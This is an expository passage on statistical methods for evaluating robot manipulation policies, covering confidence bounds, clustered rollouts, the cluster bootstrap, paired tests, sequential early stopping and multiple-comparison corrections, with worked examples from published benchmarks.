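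The physical tests used a diffusion policy trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with no other objects on the table. Vincent and colleagues ran 50 rollouts with added objects of other colours in view, which they expected to be harmless, and 50 with a second red object, which they expected to be harmful. The policy succeeded in 38 rollouts (76%) with the other colours and in 4 (8%) with the second red object, where it often failed to grasp the cup. The lower bounds on the success rate were 64.1% and 3.5%, respectively.

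If a user requires a success rate of 60%, the first setting passes at 95% confidence. If the requirement were 63%, the setting would still pass using the one-sided lower bound, but not using the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which runs from 62% to 87%. The second setting doesn't pass, because its lower bound is 3.5%. That bound alone doesn't show that the policy is unsuitable there, but the one-sided upper bound does, because it puts the true rate below about 17%.

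Like the shirt-folding trials after the laboratory's reorganisation, the two results show that an interval for a tested slice does not describe conditions outside it. An evaluator who had tested only the harmless objects would have reported a Wilson interval of 63% to 86%, but adding one more red object to the same table reduced success to 8%. Even within a broad slice such as "shifted objects", a result for one red mug does not cover a red bowl unless the evaluator drew the test objects at random from a defined set that includes the bowl.

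Intuition does not reliably predict how a policy will perform in a new condition, so the condition has to be tested. In simulation, Vincent and colleagues recoloured objects, floors or walls for five diffusion policies, each trained on a different task. The changes looked equally minor, but they clearly reduced performance in two tasks and did little harm in the other three. The simulations also tested the method. For each task, the researchers calculated 100 bounds from 40 rollouts each and compared them with a reference rate from 1,000 rollouts. Across the tasks, the bounds held in 90% to 97% of cases. If each bound had exactly a 95% chance of holding, between 91% and 99% of 100 bounds would usually hold, so the results are broadly consistent with the theory.

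Vincent and colleagues also use such bounds to compare two policies by checking whether one policy's lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound.

### Bounds on a graded score

The average of a graded score, such as the share of milestones reached, can hide a group of rollouts that achieve almost nothing. Vincent and colleagues therefore bound the whole distribution. Let $F(x)$ be the true probability that a rollout scores $x$ or less, and let $F_n(x)$ be the share of the $n$ observed rollouts that did. Then, with 95% confidence,

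$$F(x) \le F_n(x) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \text{ at once}.$$

The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, a standard result, supplies a simple value for the margin:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

For 40 rollouts, this margin is 19.4 points. Vincent and colleagues instead calculate the smallest valid margin, which is 18.9 points. Both margins hold for a distribution of any shape.

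Suppose 4 of 40 cup rollouts (10%) reach at most half of their milestones. The bound then implies that at most about 29% of all rollouts under these conditions would do this badly. The evaluator can also bound the share that reach at most a quarter, or three quarters, of their milestones without further correction. The same bound gives a lower limit on the average score, which is at most 18.9 points below the observed average if scores run from 0 to 100%.

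This flexibility widens the bound. If only the halfway mark matters, and the evaluator chooses it before the test, each rollout counts as a success or a failure. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the share of poor rollouts is then about 21%. Bounding the whole distribution makes sense when several levels of progress matter or when users with different requirements will read the results.

### What robotics papers report

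Published robot evaluations often leave out confidence intervals. Arkhangelskiy examined 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested learned policies on physical robots, including those on π0, OpenVLA and SmolVLA. They most commonly ran 10 to 20 trials per condition. None reported confidence intervals, though one mentioned a standard error. Arkhangelskiy contrasts them with the Toyota study, which ran larger tests and reported Beta posteriors. Thirteen papers are too few to estimate how often the whole field omits intervals, but they cover several of its most influential policies.

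At these sample sizes, the missing intervals would have been wide. By Arkhangelskiy's calculation, an observed rate of 70% has a Wilson interval of 40% to 89% with 10 trials and 48% to 86% with 20. Readers can calculate the interval only if the paper states the number of trials. Only 70 of the 113 papers on robot hands surveyed in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) do so. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the survey doesn't distinguish trial counts that were overlooked from those that were never reported.

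Some papers from 2026 print Wilson intervals, though these few examples can't show how common the practice is. *HAF-VLA* (2026) ran ten physical rollouts per task and gives an interval of 2% to 40% for one success in ten, with a warning that its intervals are too wide to be evidence of significant differences. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) ran 30 rollouts per task, and its best result on a gear-assembly task was 25 successes, with an interval of 66% to 93%. In simulation, where rollouts are easier to run, *DynamicManip* (2026) ran 100 per setting, which gives intervals about 19 points wide for rates near 50%. *Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning* (2026) ran 300 per condition and prints each rate with a half-width, which is at most 5.6 points at that sample size. This format saves space, but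 near 0% or 100% it hides that a Wilson interval extends further on one side of the observed rate than on the other.

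## Rollouts that are not independent

The intervals in the previous section assume that the outcome of one rollout gives no information about the outcome of another. Suppose an evaluator of the cup task marks ten spots and runs the policy five times from each. If the arm can barely reach one of the spots, all five rollouts from it will probably fail, and the last four failures add little to what the first one showed. The 50 rollouts therefore provide far less evidence than 50 independent rollouts would.

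A cluster is a group of rollouts that share a source of variation. In this example the clusters are starts, but rollouts can also share an object, a task, a day in the laboratory or a trained network. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the project mistakenly counted 3,200 overlapping trajectories as independent although they came from only 4 independent ones. The worst 5% accounted for 92.6% of the total error, all of it from two short stretches of data that appeared repeatedly in the sample. The project now prints the number of independent units beside every interval.

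Clusters also arise when nobody resets the scene between rollouts. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks, each job starts from the state the earlier jobs left behind, so one misplaced part can cause several later jobs to fail. The paper recommends treating the whole run as the unit or modelling the dependence between its jobs.

### The design effect

Suppose a test has $G$ clusters of $m$ rollouts each. Every outcome has variance $p(1-p)$, and two outcomes from the same cluster have correlation $\rho$. The sum of the outcomes in one cluster then has $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\,p(1-p)$. Adding these up and dividing by the square of the number of rollouts gives the variance of the overall success rate:

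$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{Gm}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

The fraction is the variance for $n = Gm$ independent rollouts. The bracketed term is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates that variance. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective number of rollouts.

With ten starts, five repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$, so the 50 rollouts give about as much information as 17 independent ones. Near a success rate of 50%, this widens the half-width of the Wilson interval from 13.4 to 21.6 percentage points. A repeat would add as much information as a new start if the correlation were 0, but none if it were 1, because each start would then always succeed or always fail and the 50 rollouts would be equivalent to ten. As the number of repeats grows, the effective number of rollouts approaches $G/\rho$, where $G$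 is the number of starts and $\rho$ is the correlation, so ten starts with a correlation of 0.5 can never give more information than 20 independent rollouts.

To estimate the correlation, the evaluator has to repeat at least some starts. If two rollouts from the same start disagree in a share $d$ of cases, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}.$$

For example, a success rate of 70% and disagreement in 21% of pairs give a correlation of 0.5.

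### Tested starts and new starts

Suppose the ten spots yield 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 0 successes out of five. The overall rate is 35 out of 50, or 70%, and the estimated correlation between rollouts from the same spot is about 0.5. The right interval depends on which starting spots the claim covers.

If the cup will always stand on one of these ten spots, the differences between spots cause no sampling error, because the test included them all. Only the scatter between repeats matters. With $\hat{p}_g$ as the success rate from start $g$, the standard error is

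$$\text{SE}_{\text{tested}} = \frac{1}{G}\sqrt{\sum_{g=1}^{G} \frac{\hat{p}_g(1-\hat{p}_g)}{m-1}} = 4.7 \text{ points}.$$

If the cup may stand anywhere in the area, the ten spots are only a sample, and another ten might have been easier or harder. The standard error then comes from the standard deviation $s$ of the ten rates, which is 36.8 points:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{new}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{G}} = 11.6 \text{ points}.$$

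With only ten clusters, $s$ is itself uncertain, so the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 2.26, the value from a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom.

| Claim or assumption | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Success from the ten tested spots | 61–79% |
| Success from new spots in the same area | 44–96% |
| Wilson interval for 50 independent rollouts | 56–81% |

The first two intervals are both valid, one for the tested spots and the other for new spots. The Wilson interval is too wide for the tested spots and much too narrow for new ones. The interval for new spots assumes that the ten tested spots resemble a random draw from the area, so if the operator chose mostly corners, it describes performance in corners rather than across the area.

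This distinction is especially important in a shifted slice. Fifty rollouts with the camera moved ten centimetres to the left support a claim about that camera position. But they form only one cluster for a claim about camera moves in general, so no formula can compute an interval for the general claim from them.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes test designs for different questions. An evaluator can repeat one start to see whether one policy succeeds there more consistently than another. To learn how the policies perform across a distribution of starts, the evaluator draws a new start for each round and runs every policy once from it. If the starts fall into types, drawing the types without replacement ensures that every policy is tested on each type equally often.

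### The cluster bootstrap

The formulas above assume clusters of equal size. The cluster bootstrap also handles unequal clusters and summaries other than an average. It imitates a repetition of the experiment by redrawing whole clusters from the data:

1. Choose the cluster that matches the claim. For a claim about new starts, a cluster is all rollouts from one start.
2. Draw $G$ clusters at random from the $G$ observed ones, with replacement. Some will appear several times and others not at all. Keep all the rollouts of each drawn cluster.
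3. Calculate the success rate over the drawn rollouts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting rates as the ends of the interval.

For the ten spots, this gives an interval of about 48% to 90%. If the claim is only about the tested spots, the evaluator keeps all ten in step 2 and redraws five outcomes within each. Sawada and Kasahara redrew whole tasks for LIBERO-CTRL.

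A bootstrap does not automatically account for clusters. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a study of how to encode robot actions, pools all outcomes in an evaluation unit and resamples individual episodes 10,000 times. The resulting standard error approaches $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, so this gives the Wald interval again. That is reasonable for one LIBERO task with one rollout from each of 50 different starts. An interval computed this way from several pooled tasks would not support a claim about new tasks.

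The cluster bootstrap is unreliable with few clusters, a problem that *HolidayFactory 1.0* also notes for related methods, citing Cameron and Miller (2015). In the cup example, it gives a clearly narrower interval than the 44% to 96% from the t distribution. Resampling the ten observed rates understates their variance by a tenth, and the percentiles don't account for uncertainty in the spread. With five clusters, the t interval would be nearly 60% wider than the bootstrap interval. More bootstrap draws don't help, because they don't add clusters. If every rollout succeeds, the bootstrap gives an interval of 100% to 100%, as the Wald formula does.

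### Repeated grids and single runs

The SimplerEnv reruns by Jiang and colleagues show how much the choice of claim can matter for a real benchmark. With 12 repeats of each of the 24 official starts, X-VLA succeeded in 172 of 288 rollouts, or 59.7%. If the rollouts were independent, the Wilson interval would be 54% to 65%.

A correlation of 0.5 would make the design effect $1 + 11 \times 0.5 = 6.5$, leaving about 44 effective rollouts. The interval would be 45% to 73% for new starts and about 56% to 64% for the 24 official starts alone. The correlation is an assumption, since it can't be estimated from the overall counts. The repeats help measure the official score precisely, but they provide little evidence about whether the 24 starts were an easy selection.

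Other benchmarks never repeat a condition. In *RoboSeed*, Ma and colleagues ran one policy once on each of 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, and it succeeded on 8,027. This is an efficient way to estimate an average over variants, because a new variant adds at least as much information as a repeat. However, a single failure does not show whether the policy always fails on that variant or failed by chance. Ma and colleagues say that the evaluation does not measure the stability of repeated runs.

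Their output files contain duplicate results for 101 variants, and the success labels conflict for three of them. If all the duplicates were complete second runs, repeated runs of the same variant disagreed about 3% of the time. At a success rate of 80%, independent outcomes would disagree 32% of the time, so the correlation between repeated runs would be about 0.9. This estimate is tentative because the duplicates were not a planned random sample, but rerunning a few hundred randomly chosen variants would be an easy way to settle the question.

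The variants are also clustered in 40 LIBERO tasks, with about 250 variants per task. With clusters this large, even a weak within-task correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of about 13 for a claim about new tasks, so the 10,030 rollouts are equivalent to roughly 750 independent ones.

In the same report, Ma and colleagues ran their locally trained version of LiLa-WAM, a small world-action model, five times on each of 50 two-armed tasks from the RoboTwin benchmark. It succeeded in 222 of 250 rollouts (88.8%). They give a Wilson interval of 84.3% to 92.1%, but warn that it treats the mix of tasks as fixed. Thirty-three tasks had five successes, twelve had four, and the other five had 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. These counts imply a within-task correlation of about 0.26 and a design effect of 2. If the 50 tasks were a random sample of similar tasks, the interval for new tasks would be 83% to 95%.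 Clustering matters less here than in the SimplerEnv example, mainly because each task has only five rollouts.

### Why claims about unseen objects need many objects

In the review of robot hands, Abuelsamen applies the same reasoning to claims that a policy can handle new objects. The number of objects limits the precision of these claims, so the bootstrap has to resample objects rather than trials. For a first screening, Abuelsamen suggests 20 objects with five trials each, which gives a half-width of about 20 points. A half-width of 10 points requires about 93 objects.

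These figures count each object as a single draw, which assumes a correlation of 1. At a correlation of 0.5, the 100 screening trials would be equivalent to 33 independent trials, and the half-width near 50% would be 16 points. Published tests often use too few objects under either assumption. Half of the papers in the review that report a test on unseen objects used ten or fewer, and only seven used at least 93.

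Testing 93 objects once each takes fewer rollouts than testing 20 objects five times, and it halves the width of the interval. The expense lies in obtaining and swapping the objects. If introducing a new object takes as much time as $c$ rollouts, the most efficient number of repeats per object is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-\rho)}{\rho}}.$$

With $c = 4$ and a correlation of 0.5, two repeats are best. Five would be best only if each new object took as much time as 25 rollouts.

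The object rule is part of a wider protocol, which sets a minimum sample for each kind of claim:

| Claim | Minimum sample |
|---|---|
| Success rate under one condition, to within 10 points | 100 physical rollouts, or 200 simulated |
| Difference of 20 points between two policies | 57 pairs of rollouts from the same starts |
| Ranking of shifts by the damage they do | 40 rollouts per shift |
| A particular shift lowers success | 101 rollouts with the shift and 101 without |
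| Success on unseen objects, first screening | 20 objects, 5 trials each |
| Success on unseen objects, to within 10 points | 93 objects |
| Computation needed for training | 3 training runs, reported as a range |

Comparing two policies on three tasks, with the 57 pairs and the screening of unseen objects, would take 942 physical rollouts, or about 16 hours at one minute each. Abuelsamen says that nobody has run the protocol and that its numbers come from calculations, not experiments with robot hands. The count of 101, for instance, assumes that success falls from 50% to 30%, so detecting a smaller drop would take more rollouts.

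### Variation between training runs

Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives two different policies, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. All rollouts of one trained policy therefore form a cluster. This doesn't matter when deciding whether to use that particular policy. But showing that one training method is better than another requires several training runs per method, because the claim extends to policies that haven't been trained yet.

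Some papers state this limit. Zhang and colleagues write that their intervals for LIBERO-MAX do not account for differences in how the policies were trained. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of data collection on physical robots, uses one training run for each real-world policy it plots and says that its error bars reflect only the sampling of rollouts.

In *Same Label, Different Interface*, Sangwan and Zhang (2026) treated each trained policy as one observation. They compared five ways of converting a policy's output into joint movements on three simulated assembly tasks. For each combination, they trained ten policies by reinforcement learning and evaluated each in 128 environments. On peg insertion, all ten policies trained with a filter that smooths the commands succeeded in at least half of the environments, compared with four of the ten trained without it. A laboratory that trained only one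 policy without the filter could have concluded that the method worked or that it failed, depending on which policy it happened to get.

To get an interval, Sangwan and Zhang resampled the ten policies in each condition and recalculated the difference between the two medians. On a nut-threading task, the median success rate was 20 points higher with the filter, with an interval from −31 to +48 points. Treating the 1,280 rollouts per condition as independent would have put the uncertainty in the difference between the average success rates at no more than 4 points. Testing each policy in 128 environments measures that policy precisely but gives no information about how the next training run will turn out.

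*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) proposed an earlier version of this approach, a stratified bootstrap that resamples training runs separately within each task and then combines the tasks into one score. Every resample includes every task, so the interval accounts for uncertainty from new training runs on the same tasks, but not from new tasks.

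Ten training runs are rarely practical when policies are tested on physical robots. *CriticHack* (2026) compared two reward functions for further training of one policy, with three training runs per reward and 40 trials of each resulting policy on a physical arm. Its two-level bootstrap resamples the training runs for each reward, then the trials within each sampled run. Resampling the trials widens the interval somewhat, but the interval is still based on three training runs per reward.

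If the bootstrap redraws only the runs, it gives a misleading interval when there are just three. One redraw in 27, or 3.7%, consists of the worst run three times, and another 3.7% consist of the best run three times. Both shares exceed 2.5%, so the nominal 95% interval extends from the worst run to the best. All three runs fall on the same side of the method's true median a quarter of the time, so this range contains the median in only 75% of experiments. Abuelsamen is therefore right to call the result from three runs a range and not an interval. With six runs, the range from worst to best would contain the median in about 97% of experiments.

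## Comparing two policies within a slice

Suppose policies A and B each run 50 times in the shifted slice of the cup task. A succeeds in 36 rollouts (72%, with a Wilson interval of 58% to 83%) and B in 43 (86%, with an interval of 74% to 93%). The overlap between these intervals doesn't settle whether the test found a difference, though many readers would conclude that it found none. The answer depends on how the evaluator ran the rollouts.

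### Why the difference needs its own interval

Two 95% intervals separate only when the gap between the observed rates exceeds the sum of the half-widths, roughly $1.96\,(\text{SE}_A + \text{SE}_B)$, where SE is the standard error. The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is smaller than that sum:

$$\text{SE}_{B-A} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}.$$

Two policies' 95% intervals indicate a difference if they don't overlap, but they can also overlap when the difference is statistically significant. This is because the margin of error for the difference is smaller than the sum of the two policies' margins, since very bad luck for one policy rarely coincides with very good luck for the other. If both standard errors are equal, the intervals separate at a gap of 3.92 standard errors, but a gap of 2.77 is enough to rule out a difference of zero. Requiring the intervals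 to separate therefore lowers the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.6% and misses many real differences. For example, 35 and 44 successes in 50 have Wilson intervals that overlap by nearly five points, yet the 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 to 33 points.

The Newcombe interval builds the interval for the difference from the two Wilson intervals, $[L_A, U_A]$ and $[L_B, U_B]$. With $\hat{\Delta} = \hat{p}_B - \hat{p}_A$, its ends are

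$$\hat{\Delta} - \sqrt{(\hat{p}_B - L_B)^2 + (U_A - \hat{p}_A)^2} \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{\Delta} + \sqrt{(U_B - \hat{p}_B)^2 + (\hat{p}_A - L_A)^2}.$$

The lower end of the interval combines how far B's true success rate could be below its observed rate with how far A's could be above its observed rate. The upper end combines how far B's could be above and A's below. Jiang and colleagues used this interval for their SimplerEnv reruns. For 36 successes by A and 43 by B, it runs from −2 to +29 percentage points, so B could be slightly worse than A or much better.

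### An exact test for unpaired rollouts

A test addresses a narrower question than an interval. Its p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one if the policies were equally good. By convention, evaluators call the difference significant when the p-value is below 5%.

Fisher's exact test takes the 21 failures in the 100 rollouts as given and asks how they would fall if chance alone divided them between the policies. The probability that $x$ of them go to B is

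$$P(x) = \frac{\binom{50}{x}\binom{50}{21-x}}{\binom{100}{21}}.$$

B had 7 failures and A had 14. Fisher's test adds the probabilities of all splits of these 21 failures that are at least as uneven, in either direction, and gives a p-value of 0.14. Barnard's test doesn't fix the total number of failures. It calculates the probability of a result this extreme for every success rate the two policies could share, and reports the largest. It usually detects more differences than Fisher's test in small samples, but here its p-value is also above 0.05.

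The unpaired comparison is therefore inconclusive, as expected from a test this small. If the true rates are 72% and 86%, an evaluator needs about 130 rollouts per policy for an 80% chance of a significant result.

### McNemar's test for paired rollouts

If both policies ran from the same 50 starts, the record contains more than two totals. Suppose it looks like this:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
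| A succeeds | 35 | 1 |
| A fails | 8 | 6 |

The 35 starts that both policies solve and the 6 that neither solves don't help to tell them apart. The evidence lies in the nine discordant pairs, where one policy succeeded and the other failed. If the policies were equally good, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test calculates how often nine tosses would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1. With $b$ pairs in favour of one policy and $c$ in favour of the other, its two-sided p-value is

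$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c} = 2 \times \frac{1 + 9}{512} \approx 0.04.$$

When $b = c$, the p-value is simply 1. The same success rates that were inconclusive without pairing now give a significant difference. A simple 95% interval for the paired difference is

$$\hat{\Delta} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

which runs from 3 to 25 points here, although nine discordant pairs are few for a formula that assumes a normal distribution.

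Pairing helps only if the start affects both policies in the same way. The next table shows how the p-value changes with the number of discordant pairs when A's successes stay at 36 and B's at 43.

| Starts only B solves | Starts only A solves | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.14 |
| 14 | 7 | 0.19 |

If the start had no influence on the outcome, we would expect the discordant pairs to split about 12 to 5, and the p-value would match that of Fisher's test. If discordant pairs are as rare as in our example, about 70 pairs would give an 80% chance of a significant result, compared with 130 unpaired rollouts per policy.

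The result is also sensitive to individual labels. If a second scorer changed one of B's eight wins to a failure, the split would be 7 to 1 and the p-value 0.07. Rescoring changed 2.31% of labels in the Toyota study, and the same rate would change about two labels in these 100 rollouts. A difference that depends on one or two labels needs more rollouts or a review of the videos by someone who doesn't know which policy is running.

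McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Fifty pairs from ten starts, with five repeats each, don't meet this assumption when the claim is about new starts. The evaluator should instead calculate the difference between the policies for each start and treat the ten differences as the data. The choice between the paired and the unpaired test depends on how the rollouts were run. Calculating both and reporting the smaller p-value raises the chance of a false positive.

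### Why stopping at a good moment misleads

Fixing the number of rollouts in advance wastes rollouts when one policy is obviously better. But checking the p-value as results come in, and stopping once it falls below 5%, raises the false alarm rate above 5%, because that rate applies to a single test at a planned time. Even when two policies are equally good, the observed gap between them varies by chance, and each check is another opportunity for it to look significant. If each check alone has a 5% error rate, five evenly spaced checks produce a false alarm about 14% of the time and ten about 19% of the time, and the probability approaches 100% as checks continue indefinitely.

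In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between equally good policies, with up to 500 rollouts each. Applying Barnard's test after every new pair of results pushed the false alarm rate above the nominal 5%, while their own method, STEP, kept it at or below 5%.

Before starting STEP, the evaluator must choose an error rate and a maximum number of rollouts. A program then works out, for each number of rollouts, which pairs of success counts differ enough to stop the test. It spreads the error allowance over the whole test. With a 5% error rate and a maximum of 50 rollouts per policy, each round (one rollout of each policy) adds 0.1% to the allowance. For each pair of counts, the program calculates how likely two equally good policies would be to reach it without stopping earlier, across a grid of possible success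 rates. It then makes the set of stopping counts as large as the allowance permits.

Suppose B succeeds and A fails in each of the first three rounds. Two equal policies with a 50% success rate would produce this result 1.6% of the time. The allowance by then is only 0.3%, so the test normally continues. After five such rounds, the probability is 0.1% and the allowance is 0.5%, so the test can stop. At borderline counts, STEP uses a random draw to determine whether to stop, which uses more of the allowance.

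Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to recorded physical and simulated rollouts. The table shows how many rollouts per policy STEP needed to reach a decision. The physical tests used an error rate of 5% and the simulated ones 1%.

| Task | Observed success rates | Planned maximum | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel (physical) | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Folding a towel (physical) | 56% and 92% | 500 | 23 |
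| Cleaning up a spill (physical) | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate (physical) | 68% and 76% | 100 | no decision |
| Putting a spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8.4% and 38.6% | 500 | 36 |
| Putting an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40.0% and 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

In the towel test, the decision needed only 19 of the 50 rollouts per policy. Raising the maximum tenfold added only four rollouts, so a high limit adds few rollouts when the gap is large. The spill test compared one policy's performance on familiar and unfamiliar objects, which shows that the method also works for comparing two slices. Over the three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 rollouts per policy, while the better of two earlier sequential methods needed 554. Early stopping doesn't help when a test is too small to distinguish similar policies. In the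 carrot test, the gap was 8 points, and none of the methods could reach a decision with 100 rollouts per policy.

### Stopping early with graded scores

A graded score, such as the share of milestones reached, separates policies faster than binary success does when most rollouts fail but some fail later than others. *Beyond Binary Success* presents N-SCORE, a sequential method for such scores. It works with any score that has known limits, once the score is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

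The method keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at $X_0 = 1$. After each round, it multiplies the measure by a factor that depends on the two scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$X_{n} = X_{n-1}\,\big[1 + \xi_n\,(r_{B,n} - r_{A,n})\big], \qquad 0 \le \xi_n \le 1.$$

This is like betting on B, with $\xi_n$ as the share of the money at stake. The evaluator may set $\xi_n$ using all earlier rounds but not the current one. If B is no better than A, no choice of stakes makes the bet profitable on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the probability of the money ever growing twentyfold is at most 5%. The test therefore stops and declares B better when $X_n$ reaches 20, no matter how often the evaluator has checked the results.

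If $\xi = 0.5$ and B leads by 0.6 in every round, the evidence is multiplied by 1.3 each round and the test stops after 12 rounds. A lead of 0.6 followed by an equal deficit multiplies the evidence by $1.3 \times 0.7 = 0.91$. Inconsistent results therefore reduce the evidence even when they average to zero, and N-SCORE adjusts the stakes to limit this loss.

The paper replayed Toyota's comparison of pretrained and single-task policies on five simulated and five physical tasks. If a task ended without a decision, the paper counts its full number of rollouts.

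| Rollouts for both policies together | Simulated | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Original fixed plan | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP on success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE on milestones | 598 | 286 |

The savings over the fixed plan are 70% in simulation and 43% on the physical robots. On two physical tasks, cutting an apple and clearing litter, the milestones led to a decision within 36 rollouts per policy, while success counts had not led to one after 50. These stopping points come from one recorded sequence of rollouts per task, so running the same rollouts in a different order could have changed them.

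However, a policy can reach more milestones on average and still complete the task less often, for instance if it always picks up the cup but never gets it onto the shelf. If the buyer only cares about finished tasks, the evaluator should use success counts and STEP. For success counts in simulated data, STEP also needed fewer rounds to reach a decision, averaging 95 compared with 118 to 122 for N-SCORE.

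Both methods' guarantees assume independent rollouts under unchanging conditions. The physical tests by Snyder and colleagues used a handful of starts with five or ten repeats each. Running these rollouts in random order comes close to meeting the assumption if the claim is only about those starts. But if an operator ran all ten repeats of an easy start first, the test could stop before reaching a difficult one. Interleaving the policies matters for the same reason. STEP also assumes that the two outcomes in a round are unrelated. Matched starts violate this, but they probably make the test more conservative because they reduce the noise in the difference. N-SCORE's guarantee depends only on the average difference, so it also holds for matched starts.

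The guarantee is that an inferior or equal policy will be declared the winner at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that a declared winner has a 95% probability of being better. The theorem in *Beyond Binary Success* is worded as if it did, but its proof establishes only the 5% limit. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 changes to a policy, of which 10 help, and its tests detect a helpful change 80% of the time. On average, the laboratory will approve 8 helpful changes and up to 4 or 5 that don't help, so over a third of its approvals could be wrong.

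Stopping early also makes the observed gap too large on average, because a test that ends when the gap looks large tends to end when chance has inflated it. The success rates are imprecise as well, since eight rollouts give a half-width of 28 points near 50%. Early stopping therefore suits choices during development, such as which version of a policy to keep, but a slice whose success rate will appear in the final report needs its full number of rollouts.

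### Many slices, many chances of a false alarm

A sliced evaluation repeats the comparison in every slice, and each one can produce a false alarm. If two equally good policies meet in 13 independent slices, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level is

$$1 - 0.95^{13} \approx 49\%.$$

If someone looks through 13 comparisons, finds one with a p-value of 0.04, and reports that B is more robust to camera shifts, chance could easily have produced that finding.

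The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of comparisons $m$. With 13 slices, a p-value has to be below $0.05/13 = 0.0038$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of at least one false alarm stays at or below 5% even if the slices share starts or tasks. Our 8 to 1 split would no longer be significant, and even 9 to 0 would narrowly miss, with a p-value of 0.0039. For intervals, the correction raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.89, which makes each interval about 47% wider.

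Holm's correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and finds at least as many differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with $0.05/m$, $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. In the five-slice example, four p-values are below 0.05.

| Slice | p-value | Holm's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced cup | 0.004 | 0.0100 | significant |
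| Moved camera | 0.011 | 0.0125 | significant |
| New lamps | 0.020 | 0.0167 | not significant, stop |
| Clean | 0.041 | | not tested |
| Reworded instruction | 0.300 | | not tested |

Bonferroni would accept only the difference in the displaced-cup slice. Holm's limits can loosen after each accepted difference because fewer slices remain in which a false alarm could occur. If $k$ slices have no real difference, the procedure tests the first one it reaches against a limit of at most $0.05/k$, so the overall error rate again stays within 5%.

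Comparisons between several policies also need a correction for multiple comparisons. *Beyond Binary Success* compared all six pairs of four policies on RoboArena, a shared collection of physical tests, and used a Bonferroni correction to limit the overall error rate to 5%. N-SCORE distinguished all four policies after 1,419 rollouts.

With a correction for multiple comparisons, a slice needs about 77% more rollouts to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same difference if it is one of 13, but only 21% more if it is one of two. This is the reason to name a few primary slices before the test, such as the clean slice and the shift most likely to occur where the robot will work. The evaluator corrects for those alone and reports the others with intervals, as tentative findings to check with new rollouts. Choosing the primary slices after seeing the results brings back the 49% chance of at least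 one false positive. A claim that the gains in two slices differ requires its own test, even if one gain is significant and the other is not.

### How many record claims can be proved from averages

Most papers that claim a new record on a benchmark publish only average success rates. Jiang and colleagues asked how many of these claims a reader can verify. For each new record, they took the previous best score as given in the new policy's own paper and considered a one-sided paired test at the 5% level. For a benchmark with $S$ rollouts per task, its test statistic is

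$$Z = \frac{L}{\sqrt{\dfrac{S}{S-1}\displaystyle\sum_t \left(s_t - \dfrac{d_t^2}{S}\right)}},$$

where $L$ is the number of additional successes of the new policy, $s_t$ the number of discordant pairs in task $t$, and $d_t$ the new policy's net gain in that task. The gain is significant if $Z$ exceeds 1.645.

The averages reveal $L$ but not the discordant pairs. Jiang and colleagues therefore derived two bounds on the gap. Below the lower bound, the result can't be significant even if every discordant pair favours the new policy. From the upper bound on, it is significant even if the two policies' failures overlap as little as possible. Between the bounds, the averages are compatible with both verdicts, as 36 and 43 successes were in our example. Applied to one LIBERO suite with 500 rollouts, the formulas give these limits:

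| Previous record | Significance possible from | Significance certain from |
|---|---|---|
| 85.0% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| 97.0% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| 99.0% | 99.6% | 100% |

When the record is 99%, only a perfect score can be shown to be better. Improvement is even harder to show on SimplerEnv, because its four WidowX tasks have only 96 starts in total. X-VLA solved 92 of them, and the best score in the paper's comparison corresponds to 94. A difference of two successes cannot be statistically significant, whichever starts each policy solved.

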